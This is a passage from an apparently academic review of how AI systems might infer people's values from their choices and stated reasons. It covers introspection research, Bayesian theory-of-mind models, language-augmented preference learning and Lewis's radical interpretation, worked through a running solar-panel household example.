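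Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran a similar experiment with political statements in Argentina, reported in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*. Unlike an earlier Swedish study, it found no change in how people intended to vote, but people were less confident about their manipulated answers even when they hadn't noticed the manipulation. A value learner could therefore ask people how confident they are as well as what their reasons are, though the raters in the face experiment heard no less certainty in the explanations of swapped choices.

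These experiments are a particular warning for AI systems that check their conclusions with the user. Suppose a system wrongly infers that the household prefers a coal contract and asks, "You chose price over emissions here. Why?" The household may well supply a good reason, and the system would count its mistake as confirmed. It would be safer to ask the household to restate its preference before showing it the system's guess.

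### The conditions for a reliable report

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that psychologists were treating very different kinds of report as one. They proposed treating a report like any other measurement, which requires a theory of how people produce it. In their theory, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. Short-term memory holds perhaps four familiar items at a time, and people have to retrieve anything older from long-term memory, which keeps only part of it.

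Somebody who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head will at some point hold 315 (seven times 45) in mind and can say so. The same person can't report how they know that three and four make seven, because the answer comes without intermediate steps. Practice also removes steps, so a household that has renewed the same electricity contract every year may have little to report about how it decides.

The theory implies that reports are most reliable when people give them during the task or immediately afterwards, about one particular occasion, and about something they were attending to anyway. A subgoal that someone mentions unprompted is much better evidence than a "yes" to the question "Did you have a subgoal of this kind?", because a person who says "yes" could be guessing what the experimenter wants to hear. Omissions are weaker evidence than statements, since people stop talking when a task gets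 difficult.

There is good evidence that reports meeting these conditions match behaviour. Ericsson and Simon describe a card-sorting experiment in which people said where they would put each card before placing it. In 34,408 trials, they put the card somewhere else only 11 times. This was a fairly easy test, because people were announcing what they were about to do and had little to reconstruct.

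Ericsson and Simon argue that the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review mostly broke these conditions. Some questions asked people to compare themselves with participants in another version of the experiment, whom they had never seen, so they could not answer from memory. Other questions asked how people would have reacted to a story with some passages missing. Ericsson and Simon also say that in most of the studies too much time passed before the question, but Nisbett and Wilson say that almost all the questions came immediately, often within seconds.

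Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon less than it seems. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their current sensations, plans and evaluations, and often the intermediate results of their thinking, which is most of what Ericsson and Simon claim. Ericsson and Simon do not defend asking people "why" questions. They warn that, for many activities, people may not have direct access to their motives, so someone who has to give a motive will infer it.

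This makes some stated reasons better evidence than others. An explanation that the household writes on a subsidy form months after buying panels meets almost none of Ericsson and Simon's conditions, while a recording of the couple going through the quotes meets most of them. If one of them says "that's another 40 tonnes of carbon" while comparing two offers, the observer learns that the speaker was thinking about emissions, but still has to work out whether emissions affected the choice.

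### Comparing reported weights with choices

Nisbett and Wilson proposed counting a report as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to decisions in which people trade off several features, as they would when buying solar panels.

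Their five studies had 1,144 participants after exclusions. In three of the studies, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The instructions told participants to pay attention to how they chose, but didn't say they would be asked about it later.

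The researchers then fitted models to each person's choices. The standard model gives an option the value

$$U = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_9x_9$$

where $x_1$ is how much of the first feature the option has, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w_1$ is the weight the person puts on it. Weights run from −1 to 1, since some people may dislike a feature that others like. The fitted weights are the ones that best account for the 100 choices.

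Earlier studies had assumed that everyone weighs everything in this way, but only 40% of these participants did. The rest used one or more of three shortcuts: deciding by a single feature, giving equal weight to every feature they considered, or looking only at which option was better on each feature, not by how much. Combining these shortcuts gives six possible methods, including the standard one.

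The method can change the choice even if what the person cares about stays the same. Suppose the solar-panel household gives savings a weight of 0.9 and emissions a weight of 0.2. Quote A scores 0.8 for savings and 0.3 for emissions, and quote B scores 0.6 for savings and 0.9 for emissions.

| Method | Quote A | Quote B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh everything | 0.78 | 0.72 | A |
| Savings only | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
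| Equal weights | 1.10 | 1.50 | B |
| Only which quote is better on each feature | 0.90 | 0.20 | A |

Three of these methods lead to the same choice here, so telling them apart takes many choices between varied options. An observer who assumed the wrong method could also get the weights wrong. If the household used equal weights and picked B, an observer using a model that weighed everything would wrongly conclude that the household cared a lot about emissions.

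After making their choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each feature. They also read a description of each shortcut and said how well it matched what they had done. For each person, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones.

| Choices | Average correlation | Without people who used one feature | Named the whole method correctly |
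|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same set for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, new set for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

Guessing would get the whole method right about 17% of the time. One column excludes the single-feature users because they only had to name their feature to get a correlation of 1. They made up about half of the people who chose homes, but excluding them lowers the averages only slightly.

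These correlations surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the housing task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted a correlation of 0.80, and nobody predicted a higher one. Their average prediction for naming the method was 36%, which was almost exactly right.

In the remaining two studies, each observer saw all the choices of one earlier participant, then reported that person's weights and method, with a bonus for accuracy. The earlier participants had received no such bonus but were still more accurate. Their average correlations were higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. The participants were also more likely than the observers to name the right method.

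People seem to know something about their own choices that nobody could work out by watching them. Morris and colleagues think this is probably introspection, but they can't rule out other private knowledge, such as memories of past house-hunting. People with more experience of such choices were no more accurate, though, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

Two differences in method may explain why Nisbett and Bellows found no such advantage. Their readers judged the effects of details that had no obvious bearing on the rating, while Morris and colleagues put every relevant feature in a labelled table. Nisbett and Bellows also compared group averages. If one reader liked the applicant more for spilling the coffee and another liked her less, both could have known this about themselves, but the average would hide it. The newer study compares each person's report with that person's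 own choices, which is the comparison a value learner needs.

The higher figures warrant caution. Few real decisions come as a table of nine features, and people may find an unlabelled influence harder to notice. Homes and films are also fairly uncontroversial subjects, and people may be less willing to see or admit what influences them when they choose between job applicants. People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the measured traits predicted it, including how introspective people thought they were. An AI system therefore can't find out whose reports to trust by asking people how well they know themselves.

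The fitted weights are also an imperfect measure, because fitting them requires assuming that people used one method throughout and that no feature changed the importance of another. Morris and colleagues argue that errors from these assumptions mostly add noise, in which case the correlations understate people's accuracy.

The main limit for value learning is that the fitted weights describe what drove the choices, including any mistakes. If impatience makes a household put too much weight on the purchase price, an accurate report of its weights will include that excess.

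An observer can express the dispute over introspection as a question about likelihoods. Suppose a household names its real motive with probability $q$ and otherwise gives a stock answer, which is "to save money" 70% of the time and "for the climate" 30% of the time. If $q = 0.5$, a household that cares about money says "to save money" with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.85$, and one that cares about the climate says it with probability $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$. Hearing "to save money" therefore multiplies the odds that the motive is money rather than the climate by $0.85/0.35$, or about 2.4. Hearing "for the climate" multiplies the odds of the climate motive by $0.65/0.15$, or about 4.3.

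The less common stock answer is stronger evidence because people are less likely to give it without good reason. Among neighbours who all like to be seen as green, the other answer would be stronger evidence. If Nisbett and Wilson's account held for this decision and $q$ were zero, neither answer would change the odds. Answers that contradict the household's choices need separate rules.

### Turning recorded speech into models

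Think-aloud reports come closest to meeting Ericsson and Simon's conditions, but researchers traditionally transcribed and coded each recording by hand, so classic studies often had only a few participants. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated both steps. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic.

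A speech-recognition model transcribed the recordings, and a language model converted each transcript into a graph of the person's search. Each point in the graph is a set of available numbers, and each line is an operation. If a player with the numbers 1, 3, 5 and 12 says "five minus three is two", the graph gains a line from {1, 3, 5, 12} to {1, 2, 12}. A separate program checked the arithmetic and sent faulty graphs back for correction up to five times.

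The researchers dropped about a fifth of the trials because the recording contained nothing relevant to the game, leaving 4,947. Two human coders each took over eight hours to code a sample of 50, so coding the full set at that pace would have taken 816 hours. The best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took under two hours and cost $74. It agreed with the human coders less than they agreed with each other, but Wurgaft and colleagues judge its graphs good enough for studying broad patterns.

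Talking slowed people down a little, from 118 seconds per problem to 125. They solved 49% of the problems, compared with 53% for a group that worked silently, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The same problems were hard for both groups, so there was no sign that talking had changed how people reasoned. Wurgaft and colleagues cite a review of 94 earlier studies that reached the same conclusion.

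The graphs contain information that answers alone do not. Among people who failed problems that require division, 47% never tried dividing. An observer who saw only the failures couldn't tell whether these people had tried to divide and got it wrong or had never thought of it. A value learner often needs the same distinction. A household that considers emissions and dismisses them differs from one to which they never occur, and only the second might change its mind on seeing the figures. (Silence is weak evidence of this, of course, since people don't say everything they think.)

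Coding motives would be harder than coding arithmetic, because the program could check that five minus three is two, but no program can check that "the roof's due anyway" is a remark about cost. Even in the game, the graph could not represent some useful thoughts, such as a player's hunch that the solution must involve multiplication.

Xie and colleagues use people's reports to find a model of the decision itself. Their 72 participants talked through 19 choices between gambles. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then wrote candidate models as short programs that take in a gamble and return a choice. After each round, the researchers gave it the best program so far to improve on. The researchers ran the search ten times for each person using choices alone and ten times using choices and speech, and kept the best program from each condition.

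Each program received a score, called BIC, on ten choices that the language model had not seen. The score improves when the program gives the person's actual choices a higher probability, and worsens with each adjustable number in the program. The searches with speech did better on average and produced the better program for 59.7% of the participants.

That figure is modest. Speech helped with 43 people and did not help with 29, and 72 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. The average improvement was statistically significant because the gains tended to be larger than the losses. The researchers also seem to have used the same ten choices to select the best program and to score it, which would inflate the scores in both conditions.

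A better score doesn't prove that the program works the way the person does. A program that compares two gambles directly and one that first works out an overall value for each can make the same predictions, because under noisy rationality only the difference between the values matters. When two programs differ only in this way, the score can't favour either, so the evidence would have to come from the person's speech.

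It is also unclear how much of the change in program type, which affected 69.4% of the participants, was due to speech. A language model writes somewhat different programs each time, and Xie and colleagues don't report how often two searches using choices alone would produce different types. There were three main types, so if they were equally common and each search produced one at random, two searches would differ 67% of the time. The types probably weren't equally common, and the direction of the changes suggests that speech had some effect, but repeating the search without speech would have been a simple and valuable check.

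A language model may also make a speaker's thinking appear more coherent than it was. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) gave GPT-4.1 what ten chemistry students had said while solving problems and asked it to continue as a student would. It wrote longer and tidier thoughts than the students had, and its continuations followed from the previous remark much more closely than the students' own next remarks did. When one student had said only "Two atoms", the model set out a solution to the whole problem. Giving it more context made the effect stronger.

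Borchers and colleagues tested how a model writes such speech, so their result is only indirect evidence about how a model reads it. Still, the same tendency would cause errors in coding. The couple with the quotes might say, "Eight years. Hm. The roof, though. What did Anna pay?" A model could summarise this as a wish to recover the cost before the roof needs replacing, which is a reasonable motive but perhaps not one that either of them had. The summary would also be more convincing than the recording, so the error would be hard to spot. A person could at least check the summary if the coder had to attach the exact words behind each motive and mark unclear remarks as unclear.

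### Beliefs about one's own values

People can be wrong about what they value, so even a perfect record of what they think about their values would leave room for error. Suppose a household buys a battery because it believes it wants to be independent of the grid, then finds that it doesn't care about independence. It would probably say "we thought we wanted that", which is how people talk about a belief that turned out to be false. If its wants had merely changed, it would be more likely to say "we used to want that".

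People seem to learn about their own values from evidence, including how they feel about things once they have them. They also discount some of that evidence. If the household is delighted with its panels, this suggests that it values what they provide, but this is weaker evidence if the household realises that most of the delight came from a charming installer.

To state its values accurately, a household therefore has to form a correct belief about what it values and then report that belief correctly. If there are only two possible motives and each step goes right 90% of the time, the report will match the real motive with a probability of $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ (two errors cancel out). Better questions, quicker recording and more careful coding can improve only the second step. Morris and colleagues' correlations don't measure the first step, because they compare what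 people said with what they chose.

This account assumes that the belief is about something that already exists, which may not always be true. Some people in the park favoured one side of the surveillance question in their ratings and defended the other a few minutes later. They may have had no settled view at the start, and being asked for their reasons may have helped them form one.

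## Inferring beliefs and values from actions and statements together

Stated reasons and choices can both mislead, but an observer who has both can combine them in one calculation. The calculation starts with a model in which a household's actions result from its values, its beliefs about the world and limits on how well it plans, such as impatience. The same factors also influence what the household says. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to infer which values and beliefs probably led to the observed actions and statements.

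Write $v$ for the household's values, $b$ for its beliefs, $k$ for its planning limits, $a$ for its actions and $s$ for its statements. Then

$$P(v,b,k \mid a,s) \;\propto\; P(v,b,k)\;P(a \mid v,b,k)\;P(s \mid a,v,b,k)$$

The left side is the probability of one complete explanation of the household, given the evidence. $P(v,b,k)$ is the prior probability of that explanation. $P(a \mid v,b,k)$ is the likelihood of the actions, which usually comes from a model of noisy rationality. $P(s \mid a,v,b,k)$ is the likelihood of the statements, which also depends on the actions because people often talk about things they have already done.

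### The solar panels with statements added

Suppose the observer considers only two motives, money and the climate, gives each a probability of 50%, and takes the household's beliefs and planning limits as known. The numbers are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if climate | Probability if money | Climate motive afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the panels | 0.73 | 0.73 | 50% |
| Says "for the climate" | 0.9 | 0.4 | 69% |
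| Pays extra for green electricity | 0.6 | 0.1 | 93% |

As before, the purchase doesn't help the observer choose between the two motives. The statement does help, although 40% of money-minded households would also make it (perhaps because it sounds good), and it raises the probability to $0.9/(0.9+0.4) = 0.69$. Buying green electricity multiplies the two terms by 0.6 and 0.1, which raises the probability to $0.54/(0.54+0.04) = 0.93$. This last step assumes that the household didn't buy green electricity just to live up to what it had said.

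Now suppose the household signs up for green electricity first and later infers its reason from its own behaviour: "We pay extra for green power, so it must have been the climate." It would say this whatever its motive had been, so the statement is equally likely under both motives and cancels out. The observer should then rely on the electricity contract alone, which gives $0.6/0.7$, or 86%. An observer who still used likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.4 for the statement would reach 93%, because they would be counting the contract twice, once directly and once through the statement inferred from it.

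What an observer can infer about people's values from their actions depends on what those people believe. Suppose the "green" electricity really comes from coal, and the observer doesn't know whether the household realises this. The household pays extra with a probability of 0.6 if it cares about the climate and believes the label, and 0.1 otherwise. If the four combinations of motive and belief start out equally likely, paying extra raises both the probability that the household cares about the climate and the probability that it believes the label from 50% to 78%. If the household later mentions that it knew about the coal, the probability that it cares about the climate falls back to 50%.

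### Agents who are ignorant or impatient

Psychologists call this kind of model a Bayesian theory of mind because it treats understanding other people as Bayesian inference about what they want and believe. In a well-known task by Baker and colleagues, people watched a student cross a campus to choose a food truck. The student could not always see which trucks were there. A student who passes the nearest truck, looks round a corner and turns back probably hoped to find a truck they liked better there.

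*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) extended such models to people who plan badly. It gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who treats all mistakes as random will probably conclude that this person prefers to smoke, since random errors wouldn't produce the same choice every day.

Their agents walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. An agent may have false beliefs about which restaurants are open. It may also discount hyperbolically, which means dividing any utility that arrives after a delay $d$ by $1 + kd$. With $k = 1$ and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the agent prefers $100 now. But it also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and will switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

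The consequences depend on whether the agent foresees this change of mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donut shop gives the agent 10 on arrival and −9 one step later, and a vegetarian café two steps further on gives 2 and then 4.

| Steps from donut shop | Value of donuts | Value of café |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10/4 − 9/5 = 0.70 | 2/6 + 4/7 = 0.90 |
| 1 | 10/2 − 9/3 = 2.00 | 2/4 + 4/5 = 1.30 |

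Evans and colleagues call an agent naive if it doesn't foresee that it will change its mind. Such an agent sets out for the café and ends up eating donuts. A sophisticated agent knows this will happen and takes another street, provided the detour is short.

The observer inverts these models to infer the agent's utilities, beliefs, discounting, noise and type together. If an agent heads towards the café but turns into the donut shop, it is either very erratic or naive. If it is naive, it must value the café more than the donuts, but not by so much that it would have resisted them.

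In one test, an agent ate donuts on two occasions and reached the café by a detour on a third. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version that didn't allow for inconsistent planning inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the detour only as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. This result is too close to an even split to confirm the model, but it suggests that people weren't just counting visits.

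Evans and colleagues asked people to explain a single walk without telling them what the agent knew. False beliefs and ordinary preferences were more popular explanations than temptation. One person suggested that the agent hadn't known about a closer donut shop. The walk fits all three explanations, so a statement from the agent would help to distinguish them. If the agent said "I only meant to walk past", that would be some evidence for temptation.

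However, a statement would not settle what counts as the agent's preference. In the model, the agent's real preferences are its utilities before discounting, so the donuts are a temptation. Another description is that the agent prefers the café from a distance and the donuts up close. Choosing between these descriptions requires a normative assumption.

### Models that add language

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that infers a person's goal from their movements and requests. CLIPS models the person as picking a goal, planning what both they and the assistant should do, and then acting on the plan with some noise. Now and then, the modelled person also chooses a few important steps of the plan and puts them into words. A language model estimates how probable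 the person's actual words are given each set of steps they might have had in mind.

This lets the assistant deal with vague requests. In one puzzle, a player asks for a red key when there are three on the board, and the assistant fetches the only one that fits the gem the player seems to be heading for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the system on 30 puzzles like this and 25 household tasks, such as laying a table, and measured the average probability it gave to the true goal.

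| Evidence used | Keys and gems | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Guessing at random among the four gems would give 0.25, so the actions were of little use without the words. One hundred people averaged 0.67 on the gem puzzles. The gain from combining actions and words depends on the puzzles, which the researchers wrote to include ambiguous requests.

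The assistant also has to leave its own actions out of the evidence. Otherwise, if it has stood still so far, it might infer that the player's plan needs no help and keep standing still. A system that put the solar-panel household on a coal contract by default could make the same mistake if it treated the contract as evidence of what the household wants.

CLIPS can treat words and actions as independent once it has assumed a plan, because its speakers only mention real steps of their plans. That assumption is reasonable for requests like "pass me the red key", but less so for explanations, where the speaker may be inventing a motive for something they have already done.

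*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) models the likelihood of a statement as depending on the person's action as well as their values. It learns from a driver who corrects a semi-autonomous car and comments at the same time. A pull on the steering wheel near some traffic cones is ambiguous, since it moves the car away from the cones but also out of its lane and perhaps into a puddle. If the driver adds "Stay far from the cones!", a language model identifies the feature the remark is about, suggests how much to change that feature's weight in the reward function, and rates its own confidence.

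For each feature, the update amounts to a weighted average of the change the steering suggests and the change the words suggest:

$$\text{change} = w \times \text{steering} + (1-w) \times \text{words}, \qquad w = \frac{\Lambda\sigma^2}{\Lambda\sigma^2 + 1}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the system's uncertainty about what the words mean, and $\Lambda$ is how firmly it holds its current estimate. With $\Lambda = 1$, the words get 80% of the weight if the remark is clear ($\sigma^2 = 0.25$) and 20% if it is vague ($\sigma^2 = 4$). For features the driver didn't mention, the system sets $\Lambda$ high, so the steering hardly changes their weights.

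In simulations, using the words alone worked about as well as combining them with the steering. With 15 non-expert drivers, using both gave significantly lower errors than using either alone. The steering added more information in this case because real drivers said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature. One driver said "coin" instead of "cone", and the system still interpreted this correctly because there was a cone on the road and no coin.

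The drivers had seen the correct driving style beforehand and were trying to teach it, so the study didn't test whether the system can discover preferences people already have. The system could also count the same correction twice, as with the household's remark about its own electricity contract. The language model is given the effect of the steering when it estimates what the words mean, and the update then adds the steering as separate evidence. If the language model inferred the driver's intention from the steering alone, the words add no new evidence.

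People's statements are often about beliefs, such as "the panels might pay for themselves". In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) translate such sentences into claims about probability. "Might" means that the person gives a claim a probability of at least 20%, "believes" means at least 75% and "must" at least 95%. They chose these thresholds to match ratings from participants who watched a player search boxes for keys and rated sentences such as "The player believes that box 3 is empty."

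The model's scores correlated at 0.76 with the human ratings. The correlation fell to 0.10 when the researchers assumed that the player already knew where the keys were, and to 0.40 when they assumed that the player just moved towards the goal without planning to fetch keys first. An observer apparently needs to model both the player's beliefs and the player's planning to interpret such statements. However, the statements came from onlookers. To learn from a player's own words, the observer would also need to know how likely the player is to say them in each state of mind.

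Researchers wrote most of these models by hand, one task at a time. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, have a language model write them instead. It reads a description of the situation and writes a small program that sets out what the person can see, want and do. A separate program then does the Bayesian calculation. On the food-truck task and others involving mazes and rough terrain, the results matched human judgments more closely than the language model's own answers did, whether it answered directly or wrote the program first but skipped the Bayesian calculation. A system could perhaps write a model of the solar-panel household in the same way, covering its local tariffs, the subsidy and what the installer said.

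### How to check the answers

Researchers have no record of a person's true beliefs and desires to check such a model against. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that, without such labels, a system that seems to infer mental states may only have learned something correlated with them. They therefore test their system in a simulated town with 24 places to visit, where some pedestrians wrongly believe that certain places are closed.

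Their neural network first estimates a pedestrian's desires and beliefs, then predicts the destination from those estimates and the current path. A researcher can edit an estimate and see how the prediction changes. Giving a pedestrian a different desire moved the predicted destination to places that suited that desire. Editing the beliefs so that the pedestrian thought a place was closed made it a less likely destination, though this effect was less clear.

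In this town, the main clue that somebody has a false belief is that they stop visiting a place they used to like. This works because the simulated pedestrians' preferences never change. A real person who stops going to a café may think it has closed or may be tired of the food, and asking them is probably the quickest way to find out which.

Many other studies use human judgments as the standard, and people seem to infer motives in a broadly Bayesian way. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had people repeatedly choose between two ways of splitting money with another player, or predict such choices. Suppose somebody chooses 3 each over 4 for themselves and 1 for the other player. They may be generous, or they may feel guilty about being ahead. The observer can separate these motives by offering 3 each against 2 for the chooser and 5 for the other player. Somebody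 generous enough will take the second option, while somebody who only dislikes being ahead will not.

A model that kept a probability distribution over such motives, and updated it after every choice, matched people's predictions better than non-Bayesian models did. It also beat more than 15,000 models that sorted players into types, such as selfish or fair. But the people making predictions started out expecting players to mind being behind more than being ahead, when on average the players minded being ahead more. A system that agrees perfectly with human judges could therefore share their mistakes.

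### Inferring values from other values

Actions and statements still leave gaps in what an observer knows about a person's values. For example, de Font-Reaulx has never had to run away from a scorpion. He argues that an observer can fill in many of these gaps because values have a rational structure, so an observer who knows a person's basic values and beliefs can work out what else the person values as a means. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health.

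He proposes a formula for the value of an outcome $o$:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The first term, $r(o)$, is how much the person values $o$ for its own sake. The impacts cover what $o$ leads to. In the simplest version, each one equals

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x) - V(\neg x)\big]\,\big[P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \neg o)\big]$$

which is how much the person cares about $x$, multiplied by how much they think $o$ changes its probability. Suppose the observer has learned that meeting a low-emissions target is worth 10 to the solar-panel household, and that the household thinks a heat pump would raise its chance of doing so from 20% to 70%. The heat pump should then be worth $10 \times 0.5 = 5$ to it, before counting the cost, even if it has never considered buying one. If it wrongly believes that heat pumps make no difference, the value is zero.

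The outcomes in the sum must not overlap. Avoiding flu is valuable partly because it avoids missing work, so an observer who adds a vaccination's impact on flu to its impact on missed work will count the missed work twice.

The argument is most convincing for disasters. A scorpion in the bed or a global catastrophe would make nearly anything a person might want harder to get, so the observer can predict the person's attitude without knowing their basic values very well. This supports de Font-Reaulx's claim that an AI system with a good theory of mind should easily infer that people don't want catastrophes. The prediction is much less reliable when a person's values conflict. If a developer proposes a wind farm on the next hill, the household may like that it would reduce emissions but hate how it would change the view. The observer can still use the formula to predict the household's overall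 attitude, but only by knowing fairly precisely how much weight the household gives to each concern.

Values that don't fit together at all are a harder test of the formula. Suppose the household wants lower emissions, knows that a heat pump would help and can easily afford one, but still doesn't want it. The observer could explain this by assuming that the household dislikes the noise, or could just set $r(\text{heat pump})$ to −5. An adjustment like this is always possible, so the formula can fit any set of values, however incoherent. It yields predictions only if the observer also assumes that people value few things for their own sake. The household may never have connected its views on emissions with its views on heating, in which case its values lack the structure that the inference relies on.

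It seems safer to use the structure to set priors. The observer could start with a very uncertain expectation that the household wants the heat pump, then revise it based on the household's actions and statements. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do about values that rest on false beliefs. If somebody wants to smoke only because they think it is harmless, a system might serve either the wish they have or the one they would have if they knew smoking was harmful.

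### Lewis on radical interpretation

Philosophers posed this problem before computer scientists did. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines somebody who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what goes on inside his brain, but nothing about his mind. Lewis asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. He proposes six constraints on the answer, all taken from common sense.

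| Principle | What it requires | What it connects |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, allowing for his life history | Attitudes and evidence |
| Rationalization | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | Attitudes and behaviour |
| Truthfulness | Karl tries to speak truly and expects others to do so | Attitudes and meanings |
| Generativity | Fairly simple rules give Karl's sentences their meanings | Meanings only |
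| Manifestation | What Karl is disposed to say normally expresses his beliefs | Beliefs and speech |
| Triangle | Karl's attitudes are the same in his language and in ours | Attitudes and meanings |

These principles correspond roughly to the terms of the joint model: Charity to the prior, Rationalization to the likelihood of actions, and Truthfulness and Manifestation to the likelihood of statements. The method Lewis favours begins with Charity and Rationalization, treating Karl's speech at first as just more behaviour to explain, and then works out what his words mean. He thought the philosopher Donald Davidson's approach, which begins with what Karl says he believes, puts too much emphasis on language.

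Rationalization alone does not exclude all of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations. It rules out a Karl who always does what he least wants, but a Karl who wants only to do whatever he does satisfies it perfectly. A Karl who wants nothing also satisfies its decision-theoretic form, since all his options are then equally good. Charity is needed to exclude these last two, because it requires us to assume that Karl's basic desires are roughly like ours. Lewis admits that this means judging Karl by our own opinions, and asks whether it would be better to use opinions we don't hold.

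Lewis accepts two kinds of indeterminacy. The meanings of whole sentences may not settle the meanings of the words in them, which matters little for value learning. The other kind arises when no interpretation satisfies every principle and several compromises are about equally good. His example is a compulsive thief who feels remorse. If we interpret him as wanting to steal, we can explain the stealing but not the remorse. If we interpret him as wanting to stop, this fits what he says but makes his behaviour irrational.

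He refuses to accept that two different interpretations of Karl's attitudes could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. He writes that if somebody proved they could, this would only show that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He calls this a credo and offers no proof.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, adds that the best interpretation of Karl depends on other people too. He compares Karl to a defective pocket calculator. If a physical state counts as storing a particular number in normal calculators of the same model, it counts as storing that number in the defective one, even if it then has the wrong effects. Similarly, Karl may desire fame because he is in the state that normally works as a desire for fame in people, even if it doesn't work that way in him. An observer could therefore use what it has learned about most people to interpret someone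 whose own behaviour makes little sense.

Lewis concludes that if several interpretations are still tied after all this, Karl's attitudes are themselves indeterminate wherever the interpretations disagree. The joint model has no direct way to represent this. A probability of 50% for each of the household's motives means that the observer doesn't know which one is right, but the calculation would give the same figure if the household had no definite motive.

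## Weighing choices against stated reasons when they conflict

Suppose the solar-panel household picks a coal contract over a wind contract, then writes on the order form that emissions matter most to it. An observer who knew how likely each kind of household was to make this choice and give this reason could use both in the joint calculation. Usually nobody knows those probabilities, so the observer needs another way to decide how much the choice should count against the reason. The simplest is a fixed priority rule, such as believing the reason whenever the two disagree. Liscio and colleagues tried several such rules on a Dutch survey about energy policy.

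### The energy survey

The survey took place in April and May 2020 and was meant to help the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân draw up an energy policy. Each of the 1,376 participants split 100 points among six policies and could write a motivation for each policy they gave points to. Of these participants, 876 wrote a total of 3,229 motivations. Four annotators marked the values mentioned in each motivation and found 18 different values. Liscio and colleagues kept the five most frequent. The task was to rank these five for each participant.

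The rules draw on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who calls valuing "deliberatively consequential" because valuing something involves, among other things, treating it as a source of reasons when it is relevant. A person who values privacy, for example, will consider how a proposal would affect it. Scheffler rejects the view that valuing is just a way of desiring, since somebody can value a colleague's leadership skills without wanting to have them. From the role of values in deliberation, Liscio and colleagues infer that if a participant reached a choice by weighing values, those values should appear in the motivation. If a value seems to support the choice but is missing from the motivation, they trust it less.

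But Scheffler's claim is about what people consider, and a participant may think hard about the landscape and then write only about costs. The inference also covers only choices that people deliberated about, and Haidt argues that moral judgments come mostly from intuition. Liscio and colleagues reply that they want to support public participation, in which deliberation helps make a decision legitimate, and aren't modelling how individuals make moral decisions. That is a good reason for officials to read the motivations, but it doesn't show that the motivations are accurate.

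### Five ways to rank a person's values

Liscio and colleagues use a value-option matrix to get from points to values. The matrix has a 1 where a value is relevant to a policy and a 0 where it isn't. Everyone starts with the same matrix, in which an entry is 1 if at least 20 motivations across all participants mentioned that value for that policy. The table below shows this matrix with the points of one imaginary participant.

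| | 1. Municipality leads | 2. Residents do it themselves | 3. Market decides | 4. A few large sites | 5. Storage | 6. Major supplier | Score | Score after MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Points* | *10* | *20* | *30* | *20* | *0* | *20* | | |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 70 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
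| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 | 50 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Method C uses only choices. It scores each value by adding the points of every policy that has a 1 in that value's row, so cooperation scores 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 = 80 and comes second. Method M counts how many motivations mention each value and ignores choices.

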